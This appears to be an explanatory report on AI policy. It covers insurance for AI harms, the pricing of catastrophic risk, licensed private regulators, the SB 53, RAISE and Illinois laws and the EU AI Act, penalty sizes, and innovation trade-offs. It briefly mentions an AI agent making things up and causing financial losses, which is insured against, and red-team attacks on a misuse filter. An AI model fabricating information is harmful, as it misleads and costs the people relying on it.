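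Fire is an easier case for insurers than AI. Fires were common enough for insurers to learn which buildings burned, and the owner of a burnt house bore much of the loss. A liability insurer has reason to prevent harm to outsiders only as far as the law makes its customer pay for it. If victims recover 5% of their losses, the insurer's reason to prevent those losses is as weak as the company's. Compulsory insurance therefore strengthens liability against companies that can't pay, but it doesn't help victims who can't trace the harm to its source.

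### What insurers cover in 2026

Until recently, companies relied on ordinary insurance policies that didn't mention AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers now specify what they will pay for, more often by excluding AI than by covering it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

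Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer at Lathrop GPM, has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Her firm says some insurers exclude any loss that involves AI. Other policies may still pay. For example, a cyber policy could cover a privacy claim, and a property policy could cover a logistics company whose AI platform fails, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

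New insurers are selling cover designed for AI. In February 2026, TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* reported that AIUC had insured an AI agent made by ElevenLabs, a voice technology company. The policy covers data leaks and money lost because the agent made something up. Traditional insurers back the policy. AIUC's standard has 50 requirements.

Customers are likely to notice losses of this kind and complain about them, so ElevenLabs already had a commercial reason to prevent them. The new exclusions make injuries to outsiders harder to insure. An exclusion gives a company with plenty of money more reason to be careful, because the company must now pay for the injury itself, but if the company has no money, the victim may get nothing.

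### Why catastrophes are hard to price

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, it expects to pay $10 million a year, and in about 95% of years the total will be within $2 million of that. It can charge each customer a little over $1,000.

Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and a single fault would cause all of their claims at once. If the fault has a 1% chance of appearing each year, the average cost is still $10 million, but the insurer pays either nothing or $1 billion, so it has to keep $1 billion available. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the annual cost rises by $80 million, and each customer's premium rises to $9,000.

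The insurer doesn't know that the chance is 1% either. Ten years without a catastrophe would only rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual chance above about 26%. The expected cost of a $10 billion loss is $1 million a year if the annual chance is one in 10,000, and $100 million a year if it is one in 100.

AIUC's founders reply that insurers can attack a model themselves and simulate failures, without waiting for claims. That should help estimate how often a known kind of attack succeeds, but not how often someone will attempt it. The founders suggest that private insurers cover roughly the first $10 billion of losses from a catastrophe and the government cover the rest. The American government helped nuclear power in a similar way, by subsidising its liability insurance. But neither the company nor its insurer would gain by limiting losses above $10 billion, unless the government charged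 for its coverage according to the risk.

### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a different role for private companies in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their scheme has four steps:

1. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profit organisations.
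3. Each AI company buys the services of one of them, which sets detailed technical requirements and enforces them.
4. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of a private regulator that misses the target.

The private regulators compete by finding cheaper ways to reach the target, not by lowering it. Suppose one charges $2 million and requires tests that cost $8 million, while another charges $1 million and reaches the same accident rate with $4 million of tests. An AI company that switches to the second regulator saves $5 million, and the public is just as safe. This would be the kind of saving that Porter and van der Linde hoped for, and the government would not have to know where to look for it.

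The scheme depends on the fourth step, because if the government can't tell good results from bad, AI companies will choose the most lenient regulator. A later article, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), accepts that governments would need enough expertise to judge results, and that the threat of losing a licence must be realistic. Its examples include road safety and consumers' access to credit, where results appear within months. Results on catastrophes would take far longer. To show with 95% confidence that companies under one regulator each have less than a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per year, a government would need about 3,000 company-years without one, which would take ten companies 300 years.

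In the US, a federal discussion draft would have the government license organisations to audit large AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar plan.

### Four laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most powerful AI models, and the EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

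| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
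| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines since August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds.

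None of the three state laws sets a required level of safety. Each developer writes its own framework and breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework. It may also loosen the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The laws mainly require disclosure and fine developers for broken promises, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. Customers can't use incident reports to compare developers, because the states keep the reports confidential and publish only anonymous summaries.

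The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an annual audit. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough. The developer may also redact the report before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted version.

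The EU's law is closer to a minimum standard. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale as well as fine its provider.

Congress may replace the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override them for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would also override them. The Senate version would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, which none of the three state laws does.

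### Penalties compared with revenue

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million. Only developers with over $500 million in revenue can face this penalty, so it is always less than 0.2% of their revenue. The table compares it with the maximum fine in the European Commission's *Article 101*, treating a euro as equal to a dollar.

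| Annual revenue | New York, first violation | Share of revenue | EU ceiling | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | None | – | $15 million | 150% |
| Just over $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | $15 million | 3% |
| $50 billion | $1 million | 0.002% | $1.5 billion | 3% |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million about every ten minutes. Suppose it has promised a month of testing in its framework, and skipping that month would bring in an extra $400 million. New York's penalty would hardly affect its decision whether to skip the testing. The EU's maximum penalty would outweigh the gain if the company thought its chance of paying it was above about 27%.

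Lawmakers chose these low figures over higher ones. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used, and for later ones at 30%, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a training run that cost $191 million, those caps would be about $19 million and $57 million.

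A violation could still cost a company more than the penalty. New York's RAISE Act doesn't let individuals sue under it, but it preserves their rights under other laws. A company that published a framework and secretly ignored it might face claims that it had misled customers, like those that nine states have brought against OpenAI.

### The burden on small companies

Safety rules can protect large companies from competition if small ones can't afford to comply. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, argued that testing is too cheap to have this effect. Wilson, then at the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimated that a good set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the $191 million spent on training Google's Gemini. In Wilson's view, new companies are kept out by the cost of training.

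Wilson's estimate of $235,000 for testing is probably low. Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking a single Anthropic filter, which would cost about $260,000 at $150 an hour. The estimate also leaves out the cost of delay. But even if testing cost ten times as much as Wilson thought, it would be little more than 1% of Gemini's training cost, so the argument holds for companies that build models of that size. For a start-up that spends $2 million adapting someone else's model, $235,000 would be a serious expense.

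The state laws mostly spare smaller developers. A developer that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million still has to report incidents and publish basic information about the model, but the penalty clauses in California and New York name only large developers. The EU is harsher on paper, because its €15 million limit on fines could exceed a small provider's entire turnover, although the Commission can impose a smaller fine. For most other breaches of the AI Act, the lower of the two limits applies to small companies, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*.

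Exempting small companies is risky because they are the most likely to be unable to pay the damages they owe. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. As developers learn to do more with less computing, a growing number of dangerous models will fall below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

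### Do strict rules help or hinder innovation?

In *Let's not forget Porter's Hypothesis when regulating AI*, Chatterjee (2023) argues that regulation can push AI companies towards safer products in fields such as health and education. The evidence includes Chatterjee's own research on dyes and chemicals, where regulation led companies further up the supply chain to innovate. Chatterjee suggests a body, like those that monitor medicines after launch, that could put warning labels on AI products and revise rules that proved too strict or too lax.

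This supports only the weak version of the Porter hypothesis. Chatterjee also writes that regulation may harm innovation while an industry is young and help it later. If that is right, it is a reason to delay regulation, at least for any part of AI that is still changing quickly.

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, warn that strict rules reduce experimentation. Regulators don't know which dangers will matter. For example, the EU's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, was over 100 pages long but never used the words "large language model" or "generative". A rule can also block the technology that would have solved the problem. Their main example is nuclear power. Companies were studying dozens of reactor designs in the 1950s, but by 1962 the American regulator accepted only "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors became the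 dominant design worldwide, although experts at the time didn't think they were the most promising for either safety or efficiency.

Liability can discourage useful work too, because a company pays for the harm its invention does but keeps only part of the benefit. Bryan and Teodoridis take an example from the economist Joshua Gans, in which one design has known benefits and known harms and another is untried. Suppose the company keeps half of the benefits, with all figures in millions of dollars and averages used for the untried design:

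| | Benefit | Harm | Net gain to society | Company's gain without liability | Company's gain with full liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known design | 100 | 45 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Untried design | 50 | 15 | 35 | 25 | 10 |

Full liability makes the company switch to the untried design, which is worse for society. But if the known design did $80 million of harm, society would gain only $20 million from it. A company without liability would still choose it, and full liability would correct that mistake. Which case better describes AI depends on the size of the harm, which is what regulators know least about.

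Bryan and Teodoridis generally prefer liability to bans, because courts can wait to see what harm occurs. They would restrict AI in advance only to prevent "specific, foreseeable, and preventable harms". They also cite a model by Acemoglu and Lensman, which suggests that when a new technology could do irreversible harm, it should be kept out of the riskiest industries until safer industries have shown that it works. These exceptions matter because liability is weakest for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company. Help with making a biological weapon is specific and foreseeable, and a filter can prevent at least some of it, so their test seems to allow a rule requiring such a filter.

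Like Porter and van der Linde, they also want rules to set goals and leave the method open. For example, if a law in 2025 had required every provider to copy the first version of Anthropic's misuse filters, the much cheaper version that followed might have been illegal. A law that set a maximum success rate for attacks would have allowed both, but the regulator would have needed its own skilled testers to check the result.
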